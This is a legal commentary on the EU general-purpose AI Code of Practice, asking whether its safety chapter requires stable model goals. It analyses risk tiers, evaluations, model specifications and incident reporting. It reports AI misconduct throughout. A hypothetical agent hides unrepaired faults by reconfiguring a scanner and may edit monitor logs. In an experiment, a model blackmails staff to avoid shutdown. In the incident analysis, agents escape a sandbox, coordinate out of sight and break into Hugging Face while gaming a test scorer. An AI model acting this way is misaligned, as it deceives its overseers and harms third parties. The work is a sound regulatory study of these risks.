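The drafters also changed what a provider had to do about the propensities on the list. The first draft linked propensities to mitigations most closely. A Signatory had to identify dangerous propensities that could lead to a systemic risk, provide an indicator for each, and sort them into tiers of severity. It then had to match every indicator or tier with the necessary mitigations. A provider that found its model tended to resist correction would have had to measure that tendency and state what it would do at each level.

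Later drafts loosened this connection. In December, the chairs allowed tiers based on capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the expected scale and type of use. In March, their example of a tier for loss of control was a model that "sabotages the development and use of future models" by corrupting their training data. They used the example to illustrate structure, without endorsing its content. This tier was based on what a model does, so it would not be enough by itself under the final text, which bases these tiers on capabilities.

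The drafts do not explain why the tiers are based on capabilities, but an earlier decision suggests a possible reason. In March, the chairs narrowed a duty to forecast future risks so that it covered only dangerous capabilities, after stakeholders had argued that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The drafters could have based the tiers on capabilities for the same reason, preferring things that providers can measure and forecast.

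The first two drafts required evaluations that could assess a model's "capabilities and limitations". The third draft required them to assess "capabilities, propensities and effects", which would have made tests of propensities compulsory. The final text loosened this requirement by joining the items with "and/or".

The drafters also reconsidered when a provider could rely on an earlier model's assessment. The third draft allowed this only for a model derived from one that had already passed the full process, and only if the provider had made no change that it could reasonably expect to alter relevant propensities or weaken the mitigations. The chairs warned that a broader category of "similar models" could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical comments. The final exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is less strict about propensities.

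The largest change to the specified risks concerned discrimination. Both 2024 drafts required every Signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The second draft described it as a risk "from model propensities" and excluded intentional misuse. In March, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of other risks for providers to consider. The chairs wrote that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better. This left loss of control as the only specified risk that depended mainly on a model's own tendencies.

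## Does the chapter require a model's behaviour and objectives to stay stable?

No sentence in the chapter requires a model's behaviour or objectives to stay stable. A provider might still owe such a duty, depending on how one reads Measure 5.1 alongside the rest of the text. The measure has at least three reasonable interpretations. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a Cambridge commentary on the EU's general-purpose AI law, said in an announcement by the institute that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

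### Three readings of Measure 5.1

On a narrow reading, robustness concerns only attackers. The chapter uses the word "robust" once, directly before "under adversarial pressure", and both of its examples are things people do to a model on purpose. A provider's lawyer could add that the drafters had other words for an unreliable or misaligned model, and that they used those words in the list of propensities but not in Measure 5.1.

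This is probably right about the word "robust", but the mitigation duty must cover more than that. Every Signatory has to treat loss of control as a systemic risk, and people can lose control of a model without any outsider's involvement. If Commitment 5 dealt only with attackers, a provider would have to assess this risk but could do little about it except withhold the model. The rules on serious incidents also imply that mitigations can break down in more than one way, since under Measure 9.2 the provider's analysis of an incident covers both "failures" and "circumventions" of its mitigations.

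The broad reading starts from the purpose of Commitment 5. Mitigations must make every systemic risk acceptable, including loss of control, which can arise from misalignment or resistance to goal modification. On this reading, mitigations that let a model's goals drift would not be appropriate, so the provider must keep the goals stable. Recital (i) supports this argument because Signatories accept in it that "purposive interpretation" is particularly important for keeping the chapter effective and future-proof. The AI Office could also read "robust" broadly without contradicting the glossary, which does not define the word.

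The last step of the argument does not follow, though, because a provider can make a risk acceptable without making the model's goals stable. For example, an agent might tend to lose track of its task after several hours' work. The provider could end every session after one hour, have a person approve each payment, or give the agent no access to payments at all. The agent would be as prone to drift as before, but the drift would do little harm. The argument would also demand too much of providers, because hallucination can be a source of systemic risk too, and the same reasoning would oblige them to build models that never invent a fact. Finally, recital (i) ties purposive interpretation to systemic risk, so it gives the AI Office no basis for acting on instability that merely annoys customers.

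A narrower version of the broad reading still holds despite these objections. The chapter in effect requires stability when nothing else would make the risk acceptable. Some agents may work too fast, for too long or with too many tools for people to contain them. The provider of such an agent has to show that the agent will stick to its intended goals, or else not put it on the market.

On the middle reading, the chapter regulates stability by requiring the provider to find out what its model tends to do (its propensities), weigh this when deciding whether to accept the risk and proceed, and inform the AI Office. This reading fits the text well, because the rules on evaluation, monitoring, reporting and updates mention propensities, whereas Measure 5.1 mentions them only in an example.

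Measure 4.1 also requires a provider to allow for instability, but not to remove it. The provider's safety margin must take account of possible changes in the sources of risk. The chapter's example is a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, but propensities are also sources of risk. A provider that expects its agent's goals to drift therefore has to allow for that drift in its safety margin.

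With one correction, the middle reading explains more of the text than the other two. If a propensity makes a risk unacceptable, the provider has to make the risk acceptable before going ahead, not just record the propensity in a report. Commitment 5 governs any safety mitigation it chooses, so the mitigation duty can include stability even without the word "robust".

Legal scholars have noticed a similar imbalance between the chapter's rules on assessment and those on mitigation. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the assessment process as well suited to finding failures that develop over time. A provider might, for example, let an agent manage customer requests for a long period and watch for unintended actions as conditions change. The paper says the mitigations work better against a single harmful request or action, and it calls the Code "far less helpful" for an agent that gradually adopts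 problematic strategies.

The AI Office could narrow the choice by publishing guidance, because recital (i) commits Signatories to follow such guidance when interpreting the chapter. The Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the European Commission describes as a way to apply the Code coherently.

### Can the model itself be the adversary?

Under the rules on security mitigations, a model can be an adversary. The glossary's definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models with access to sensitive resources, and gives the example of a model copying its own weights out of storage. Appendix 4.4 requires Signatories to protect against such copying and against sabotage by models. The measures it lists include sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach.

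However, these rules belong to Commitment 6, and the chapter does not define "adversarial pressure" in Commitment 5. Several passages suggest that the phrase can include pressure from the model itself. The rules on the safety margin and on tests of mitigations both mention subversion without limiting it to subversion by people, and Measure 5.1 lists a defence against subversion by the model. The glossary's definition of deception also covers a model that undermines oversight, for instance by sandbagging.

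The definition of deception refers to behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a regulator could apply it without proving that the model had any intentions. This also helps answer the objection that an adversary needs hostile intentions and nobody knows whether a model has any.

A provider could reply that the drafters named AI models where they meant to include them, as they did for insider threats, but did not name them in Measure 5.1. The only two attacks they mention there are attacks by humans.

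The AI Office probably has the better argument where a model's behaviour works against a mitigation, because the examples are open-ended and a monitor that an agent can switch off protects people no better than one that a user can switch off. The phrase may make little difference here, since Appendix 3.3 already obliges the provider to consider subversion when it tests its mitigations, and a monitor that the agent can disable is unsuitable for its purpose.

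The phrase cannot cover everything a model does wrong. An agent that rewrites its activity log after a monitor has blocked it is putting pressure on the monitor, but one that orders 10,000 umbrellas because it misunderstood its task is not putting pressure on any safeguard.

Training can produce a case in between. A provider might penalise an agent whenever a monitor catches it doing something forbidden. This encourages good behaviour, but equally encourages bad behaviour that the monitor misses. After enough training, the monitor may miss far more than before, although nobody attacked it and the agent may have no representation of it. This is doubtful as a case of adversarial pressure, but the monitor no longer works as planned, and Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to check for that too.

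If the model can be an adversary, its propensities help determine how strong a mitigation has to be. If an agent carries out N tasks and tries to evade its monitor in a share q of them, and the monitor misses a share m of these attempts, the expected number of missed attempts is N × q × m. With a million tasks, one attempt per 100,000 tasks and a monitor that misses one attempt in 100, the expected number is 0.1. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is just under 10%, rising to about 63% over ten million tasks.

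The provider can halve the expected number by building a monitor that misses half as many attempts, or by training the agent to make half as many. So even a provider focused only on monitoring has a reason to care about the agent's goals. But q is hard to measure. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 independent tasks with no attempts to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The result would mean little if the agent could tell it was being tested.

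### Tests that have to predict behaviour

The chapter's quality standard for evaluations comes closer to a rule about stability. In a full risk cycle, evaluations must have external validity, which means that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. They cannot do so if the model behaves differently in use, so the provider has to investigate whether the model's behaviour in the test carries over.

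But external validity is a property of the test. In the CoinRun experiment, levels with the coin at the far end would have been a poor guide to what the agent did elsewhere. Levels where the researchers had moved the coin were a much better guide and showed that the agent had learned the wrong goal. A provider that ran a test like this and correctly predicted its agent's misconduct would satisfy the standard. It would then have to decide under Measure 4.1 whether the resulting risk was acceptable.

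The glossary's entry on internal validity, the accuracy of a result within the test setting, suggests repeating an evaluation under different conditions and in different environments, perhaps varying the strength of the prompts or the mitigations each time. If the agent keeps to its task throughout, the provider has some evidence of stability. The chapter lists this as one of several ways to demonstrate validity, so a provider may choose others.

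Measure 3.2 also lists "model organisms" among its examples of evaluation methods. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have an undesirable trait. A provider could train a copy of its agent to pursue the wrong goal and see whether its evaluators notice. If they don't, their finding no wrong goal in the real agent is only weak evidence that it has none.

The provider then has to connect its results to a risk. Uuk and colleagues note that many evaluations report performance figures without linking them to loss of control. For example, a provider that reports a score for following instructions over a ten-hour task would need to explain what could happen when the agent did not follow them.

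### The model specification

A provider has to write down a model's intended goals before anyone can check whether the model keeps to them, and Measure 7.1 requires this in the Model Report. The provider must specify the principles it wants the model to follow, how the model should rank principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message). Some developers publish documents like this, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

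The Measure does not specify how detailed the document must be. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a GovAI policy brief, derives an answer from the purpose of the duty, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a provider's mitigations are appropriate. He proposes four criteria:

- The specification includes every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk. For loss of control, this means limits on how far the model may act on its own. An earlier version of Claude's constitution had no principles on autonomy.
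- Each principle is detailed enough for the risk. A ban on helping people obtain chemical weapons, for instance, leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them.
- The specification explains how the model should handle significant conflicts, such as a user's instruction that clashes with text on a website.
- The specification includes the system prompts for all the provider's own AI systems that use the model, and these match the prompts in use.

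Chan limits the third criterion to significant conflicts because covering all of them would be a huge task. He counts more than 30 principles in OpenAI's Model Spec and more than 800 potential conflicts between pairs of them. (Thirty principles make only 435 pairs, so he either counts each pair in both orders or assumes more than 40 principles.)

He also considers how the AI Office could notice omissions. For example, a company that advertises a model's ability to work alone evidently has intentions about its autonomy. A provider also could not claim to have no intentions, because the Measure assumes they exist and does not include the words "if available", which the chapter uses elsewhere to excuse providers that lack something.

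The brief gives Chan's own interpretation, which does not bind the AI Office. His fourth criterion also leaves a gap for agents. He excludes system prompts written by other companies because the provider cannot reasonably foresee them, so a customer's agent may work under instructions that the AI Office has never seen.

Apart from the check on system prompts, all four criteria concern the quality of the document. A provider could meet them with an excellent specification that its model does not follow. The chapter has no express rule against this either, but other duties partly address the problem. As Chan points out, some providers use their written principles in training. If this training changes the model's behaviour to improve safety, it is a safety mitigation, and the provider must test how far it works as planned.

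Evaluators who look for misalignment with human intent also need to know what the provider intended, and Appendix 3.4 gives them access to the specification where appropriate. If a provider justifies accepting a risk by assuming that the model will follow a certain principle, Measure 7.2 requires the provider to support that assumption in detail. Together, these rules oblige a provider to show that the model follows the parts of the specification that its safety argument depends on, but not, for example, a principle about a friendly tone.

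Publishing a specification does not guarantee that a model follows it, so evidence of adherence matters. *SpecEval* (2025) describes models' consistency with their developers' specifications as unclear and presents an automated way to audit it. One language model writes test prompts for each statement in a specification, the model under test answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. In the main comparison, the tested model and the judge come from the same developer, so that developer can hardly attribute a failure to a competitor's interpretation of its rules.

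*BMMS* (2026) reports how often models broke rules that the specifications mark as hard constraints. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, violated 41.5% of those in OpenAI's Model Spec, and a newer OpenAI model violated 31.7%. Two non-OpenAI models violated 22.0% and 23.2% of the same rules. The researchers put the models under pressure, so these rates don't show how often the models would break the rules in ordinary use. But they do show that OpenAI's models followed the company's specification no better than the other two models did.

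*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined scenarios in which all five OpenAI models tested failed to comply with the Model Spec, and found that these failures often reflected problems in the specification itself. The language models that judged compliance also disagreed, largely because they interpreted the specification's principles differently. A provider cannot show that its model follows a rule if competent judges disagree about what the rule means, which is another reason for the detail that Chan recommends.

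### When propensities change

The chapter allows a model's propensities to change, but the provider must respond when they do. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in propensities, for instance through further training, can require the provider to update its Model Report. Measure 1.3 requires the provider to reassess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing the model on the market, and sooner if, for instance, a model is likely to develop materially different propensities and this undermines the Framework.

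The deadline for updating the Model Report depends on whether the provider meant to change the model. If the provider retrains an agent in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the full risk cycle and update the report before the new version reaches the market. If the agent drifts unexpectedly, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the drift to update the report.

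A provider that does not look for drift may not notice it for months, but the duty to monitor models after release limits its ability to claim ignorance as an excuse. If the provider offers its own agents, it must monitor the model within them, and the chapter suggests examining chains of thought that outsiders cannot see.

The six-monthly updates for the most capable models add a small incentive, because a provider may skip one if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last report. The exemption omits the word "materially", and a provider can't honestly claim it without checking the model's propensities.

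If a provider discovers that its model has pursued the wrong goal since release, it must update its report even though the model has not changed. This is because another ground in Measure 7.6 covers developments that suggest the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

### An agent that resists every attack but does the wrong job

Four thousand organisations, including electricity companies, use a hypothetical AI agent to find and repair weaknesses in computer networks. Professional testers spend two months trying to turn it into a hacking tool, and its filters stop every attempt.

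During training, however, the agent earned its reward whenever the number of open security warnings fell. Repairing a weakness closes a warning, but so does changing the scanner's settings to stop reporting it. The agent has learned to close warnings, which is a proxy for the task its developers intended. It usually repairs the weakness, but it sometimes changes the settings when the repair is difficult.

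| Duty | How the provider stands |
|---|---|
| Robustness under adversarial pressure (Measure 5.1) | Probably met, if the testers were as skilled as the relevant attackers |
| Appropriate mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Breached if the agent's conduct makes a systemic risk unacceptable and no mitigation deals with it |
| Tests of mitigations (Appendix 3.3) | Met for the filters, but perhaps not for the training that was supposed to make the agent do its job |
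| Evaluation of propensities (Measure 3.2) | Probably breached if nobody tested whether the agent repairs the faults it reports as closed |
| External validity (Appendix 3.1) | Doubtful if the test networks contained only easy repairs |
| Risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Met, even if the tiers cover only capabilities |
| Decision to accept the risk (Measure 4.1) | Breached if the provider knew of the conduct and ignored it |
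| Model specification (Measure 7.1) | Met, since the provider did intend the agent to make repairs |
| Updating the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Required if the discovery materially undermines the provider's justification |

The chapter's definition of loss of control includes losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, and this agent's customers cannot rely on it to make the repairs they ask for. The provider's best defence is that its engineers can still shut the agent down, but the definition covers more than shutdown. It is harder to say whether the harm is large enough to be a systemic risk. One hidden weakness in a bakery's network is not, but the same weakness in dozens of electricity companies might be. The provider has to assess loss of control in any case.

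The answer on robustness would change if the agent also edited the logs that the provider's monitor reads, because the agent would then be subverting a mitigation. Two months of failed attacks by human testers would be no evidence that the monitor could withstand attacks by the agent.

Even a conscientious provider could miss the problem if the tiers measure only capabilities. Suppose two versions of the agent are equally capable, and so in the same tier, but the first changes the scanner's settings for one warning in 1,000 and the second for one in 20. If customers receive two million warnings a month, the first version hides 2,000 weaknesses and the second hides 100,000.

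Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe the mitigations the provider would need once a model reaches each tier. If the tiers depend only on capabilities, the Framework may contain no planned response to the second version's behaviour.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes assessing such cases by dividing the risk into three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The two versions of the agent would score the same on capability but could differ on motive. The framework's five kinds of misaligned motive are curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of the truth. None matches the agent's behaviour exactly, but sycophancy comes closest because the agent makes its results look good instead of reporting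 an unsolved problem.

The provider could add a propensity to its tiers, such as the share of closed warnings that conceal an unrepaired fault. Either way, evaluators will detect the difference between the two versions only if they compare the warnings the agent closed with the faults it repaired.

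## How does the wording apply when no one is attacking the model?

The agent that silenced its scanner was hypothetical, but researchers and companies have recorded real cases in which a model went wrong even though nobody was trying to defeat its safeguards. The most serious case began in 2026 as routine training and testing at OpenAI and ended with a break-in at another company.

### Harmful requests in ordinary words

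The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues published in September 2026, offers some evidence on how much a model's answers depend on wording and setting. They gave the models each test item in its published wording, in four variations and in a simulated deployment. The variations paraphrased the request, switched its tone between formal and casual, changed its form (for instance, to a request for a list of steps), or asked the model to reconsider its first answer. For the simulation, another language model invented a job for the tested model and a realistic setting for the request. They used the published wording only for comparison, because the models might have seen it in training.

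The table gives the results for six of the models. A higher score means safer behaviour, and the average combines the reworded requests with the simulated deployment.

| Model | Published wording | Reworded | Simulated deployment | Average | Worst response to each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
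| Grok 4.5 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Across all 18 models, rewording alone never changed the average scores by more than about 3.5 points compared with the published wording. The simulated deployments had a larger effect, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8 points and lowering DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 21.

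Llama 3.1 8B shows that averages can hide unstable behaviour. Its first three scores are within about two points of each other, but its score falls by 37 points, the largest drop of all, when only the worst response to each item counts. The model answered many items safely in one version and unsafely in another, and these differences cancelled out in the averages.

Part of any such drop is due to chance. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, at random, whatever the wording. Its average score is 90%, but it answers all five versions of an item safely only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. The worst-case score therefore cannot show whether a model is sensitive to wording or erratic. Either fault would fit the chapter's "lack of performance reliability".

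The index only partly isolates instability without an attacker, because the requests are harmful. Making a harmful request is not in itself an attempt to get round a safeguard, whether the wording is casual or formal. The simulated deployments are less clear-cut. In the example that Emmerson and colleagues publish, Llama 4 Maverick refuses a plain request for propaganda against feminist movements but complies in the simulation. The system prompt there includes the instruction to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", which is close to a jailbreak.

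A Signatory can use results like these mainly to judge whether refusals work as planned, which Appendix 3.3 requires it to consider. They provide little evidence about whether a model keeps to its goal during harmless tasks.

### Failures during innocent work

Long tasks give a model more opportunities to go wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to suit the staff, but after a month it had lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost. It also offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Newer models with better oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

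Customers caused some of these losses by talking Claude into discounts, so the experiment is only partly an example of failure without an adversary. But nobody seems to have talked it into its claim about the blazer. The experiment also gives no failure rate that a provider could use in a risk estimate.

In another Anthropic experiment, the model worked in a simulated company and had a broad goal, such as promoting American industry. It learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, reasoned that it could not pursue its goal offline, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Nobody had suggested blackmail to the model, but the researchers had set up the conflict, so the result shows that this behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

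Unwanted behaviour can also develop between systems. The same paper cites research that found adaptive pricing programs at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. This is a real example of collusion with other AI, which the chapter lists as a propensity, although the software was far simpler than a general-purpose model.

Even very rare failures matter if a model does enough work. If an agent departs from its assigned task, unprompted, once in every million tasks, and customers give it ten million tasks a year, the expected number of departures is ten a year. The provider could run the best available jailbreak tests, see every attack fail, and still know nothing about these departures, because none of them begins with an attack. Tests on ordinary tasks would help only on a very large scale, since the chance of seeing even one departure in 30,000 such tasks is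 about 3%.

This calculation treats the agent's tasks as separate from each other. At OpenAI, they turned out not to be.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model used only internally, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran many copies of them as agents in a sandbox with no open access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the trouble back to May.

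| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run gets a task that depends on online files it cannot reach. It tries to break through to the internet and fails. |
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file. Others find notes like this and start writing their own, which creates a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with information from the board. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity. |
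| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that someone or something has administrator-level control of the store, and takes it offline. |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume. Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
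| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it with the break-in, informs Hugging Face and discloses the incident publicly. |

OpenAI also commissioned an analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what went wrong in May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

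No person told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test, because they had inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant material, including solutions. METR gives a slightly different explanation, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. On either account, they were trying to succeed at the test in a way its designers had not intended, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

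OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

Training may have made the problem worse. Tse and colleagues had warned that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI's internal research model was partly trained while the message board and internet access were available, and in July agents running on that model found a new way to build a board after OpenAI had blocked the old one. This does not prove that the model learned the habit in training, but a provider checking whether further training has changed a model's propensities would have to investigate whether it did.

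The incident also changes how to interpret the earlier calculation, which gives an expected ten initial departures whether or not the agents communicate. Ten agents that each depart from their tasks alone are ten small problems for the provider, but a single departure can become a coordinated attack if the first agent leaves a note that hundreds of others read.

### Was either model within the rules?

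The Act's reach depends partly on whether a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI never released the research model mainly responsible for the break-in. The Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that are not on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach in these cases.

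The chapter's own wording is broader. Signatories may proceed with a model's "development" only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and their Framework must take account of models they are still developing. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, so these commitments cover its research models too. But the Code is a means of showing compliance with the Act, so if the Act does not apply to an unreleased model, the AI Office probably could not penalise a Signatory for breaking a commitment about that model.

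GPT-5.6 Sol is an easier case. FAR.AI tested it in July, so outsiders had access to it by then, although OpenAI does not specify in its report whether it was on the EU market during the incident. OpenAI could not argue that turning off the usual safeguards made the tested version a different model, because the glossary's definition of "model", as the chapter uses it for risk assessment, includes versions of the most advanced model with few or no mitigations.

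### Applying the mitigation and risk rules

**Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1).** OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. The chapter supports this kind of testing by requiring that evaluators have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. It also requires security measures for such evaluations, but these are aimed at "risks to model security", meaning risks to the model rather than risks from it.

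With the filters off, OpenAI was relying heavily on the sandbox. The chapter mentions sandboxes only among its security mitigations, as a way to stop a model from copying itself. Those mitigations deal with the theft or unauthorised release of a model, which is a different harm from a model breaking into another company's systems. Insofar as a sandbox protects outsiders, it fits better under Measure 5.1, whose open-ended list of examples does not mention containment.

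The phrase "adversarial pressure" could be read to include pressure from the model itself. On that reading, the sandbox was not robust, because agents found ways around OpenAI's controls in May, June and July. If only people can exert such pressure, the sandbox still had to be appropriate, and a sandbox that agents can leave is not suitable for containing them.

This is not enough to establish a breach, because Commitment 5 covers systemic risks, not every security failure. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is correct, customers may have been using a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with appropriate mitigations, even though the research environment lacked them. The AI Office would need to see OpenAI's evidence for this and decide whether the risk from the research environment was systemic.

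**Risk acceptance (Measures 4.1 and 4.2).** OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after discovering that it no longer had sole control of its software store. It had blocked the known weaknesses by then, but according to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how significant the agents' communication was.

A Signatory has to consider near misses when it identifies risks, and past circumventions when it assesses its mitigations. The chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and the events before 5 July seem to fit. OpenAI therefore had to consider those events when judging whether the risk from any model within the rules was acceptable. It has not published whether it reconsidered that judgement before restarting, or whether its risk tiers for loss of control take propensities into account.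 If the tiers depend only on capabilities, the agents' behaviour in May and June would not have moved either model into a higher one.

**Updates to the Framework and Model Report (Measures 1.3 and 7.6).** These provisions apply most directly, because both mention serious incidents and near misses without requiring an attacker. Both also cover incidents involving a "similar model", which the glossary defines as one assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Models of similar scale may have different propensities, but agents running on both models took part in the break-in, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the research model's conduct was irrelevant to the Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol.

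OpenAI must make the update only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the incident has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Only OpenAI and the AI Office can read that justification. If the Model Report assumed, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol would stay within its assigned task even with its filters off, the incident contradicts that assumption.

The test scores could also be grounds for an update. A test measures hacking skill poorly if the agents spend part of their time looking for the scorer or the solutions. Measure 7.6 covers developments that undermine an evaluation's external validity, so a provider that had relied on these scores would have to reconsider them.

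### When does a provider have to report an incident?

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines. A Signatory that learns its model was involved in an incident has two days to report it if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadlines also apply if the Signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

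The deadlines apply whether or not anyone attacked the model. The entry on cybersecurity breaches includes cyber-attacks and the theft of a model's weights by an outsider or by the model itself.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in. If Measure 9.3 applied, the initial report was due by 25 July and had to include the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, as far as OpenAI knew them. The analysis of root causes, including any mitigations that failed or were circumvented, could come later. A Signatory must send further reports at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it.

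The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI informed the Commission before the incident became public on 21 July. OpenAI therefore appears to have reported it quickly enough. It is not public whether that first notice contained everything Measure 9.3 requires.

The break-in is less certain to count as a "serious incident" in law. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not on the list, and the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other interpretation. A provider could therefore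 argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the listed harms, and that the five-day limit sets a faster deadline for such cases.

The agents gained access to Hugging Face's production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Whether this amounts to serious harm to property is arguable. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

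A second case from the same summer tests the lower limit. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site. Four security experts counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

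The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web concluded that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report, which the Commission confirmed receiving. In the separate RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

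Commitment 9 requires no separate report on near misses. A Signatory includes them in a serious incident report only if it has detected a pattern that may be connected to that incident. Otherwise, near misses are likely to reach the AI Office through an updated Model Report, which the Signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete and another five business days to submit. Unintended behaviour by an agent that does no harm can therefore go unreported for much longer than a successful attack, even when the behaviour is the same.

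### Is the chapter suited to agents?

*Regulating AI Agents* calls the chapter's approach to risk assessment comparatively comprehensive and adaptive, but criticizes its mitigations for handling a single harmful request better than gradual misconduct. The reason is that filters and refusals can block a request for weapon-making instructions, but are much less effective when the harm comes from a long series of actions that look harmless one by one, or from several agents working together.

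The paper also argues that external evaluations can miss problems that develop slowly, because they take place at set intervals. It adds that a provider cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only after another company has built the model into an agent with its own tools and working environment.

The Hugging Face incident supports much of this criticism. Leaving or reading a note in a shared folder is not dangerous, so there was no single harmful request for a filter to block. Staff who looked into the activity in June thought the test could continue.

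The best reply is that the paper gives too much weight to the chapter's examples. Measure 5.1 lists eight mitigations, but a provider must make the risk acceptable, with these or any others. If its filters cannot follow a task that lasts for days, the provider must find something that can, or limit what the agent can do. Other provisions do deal with behaviour over time. Testers must give the model the kinds of tools it is likely to have in use, and a provider that offers its own agents must monitor the model inside them. The examples in Measure 5.1 also include incident monitoring for groups of AI agents.

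A defender of the chapter could also cite the incident as evidence. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents' activity before the break-in, and the company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On this view, OpenAI needed to act on the information it had, and the chapter's rules on near misses and past circumventions are meant to encourage that.

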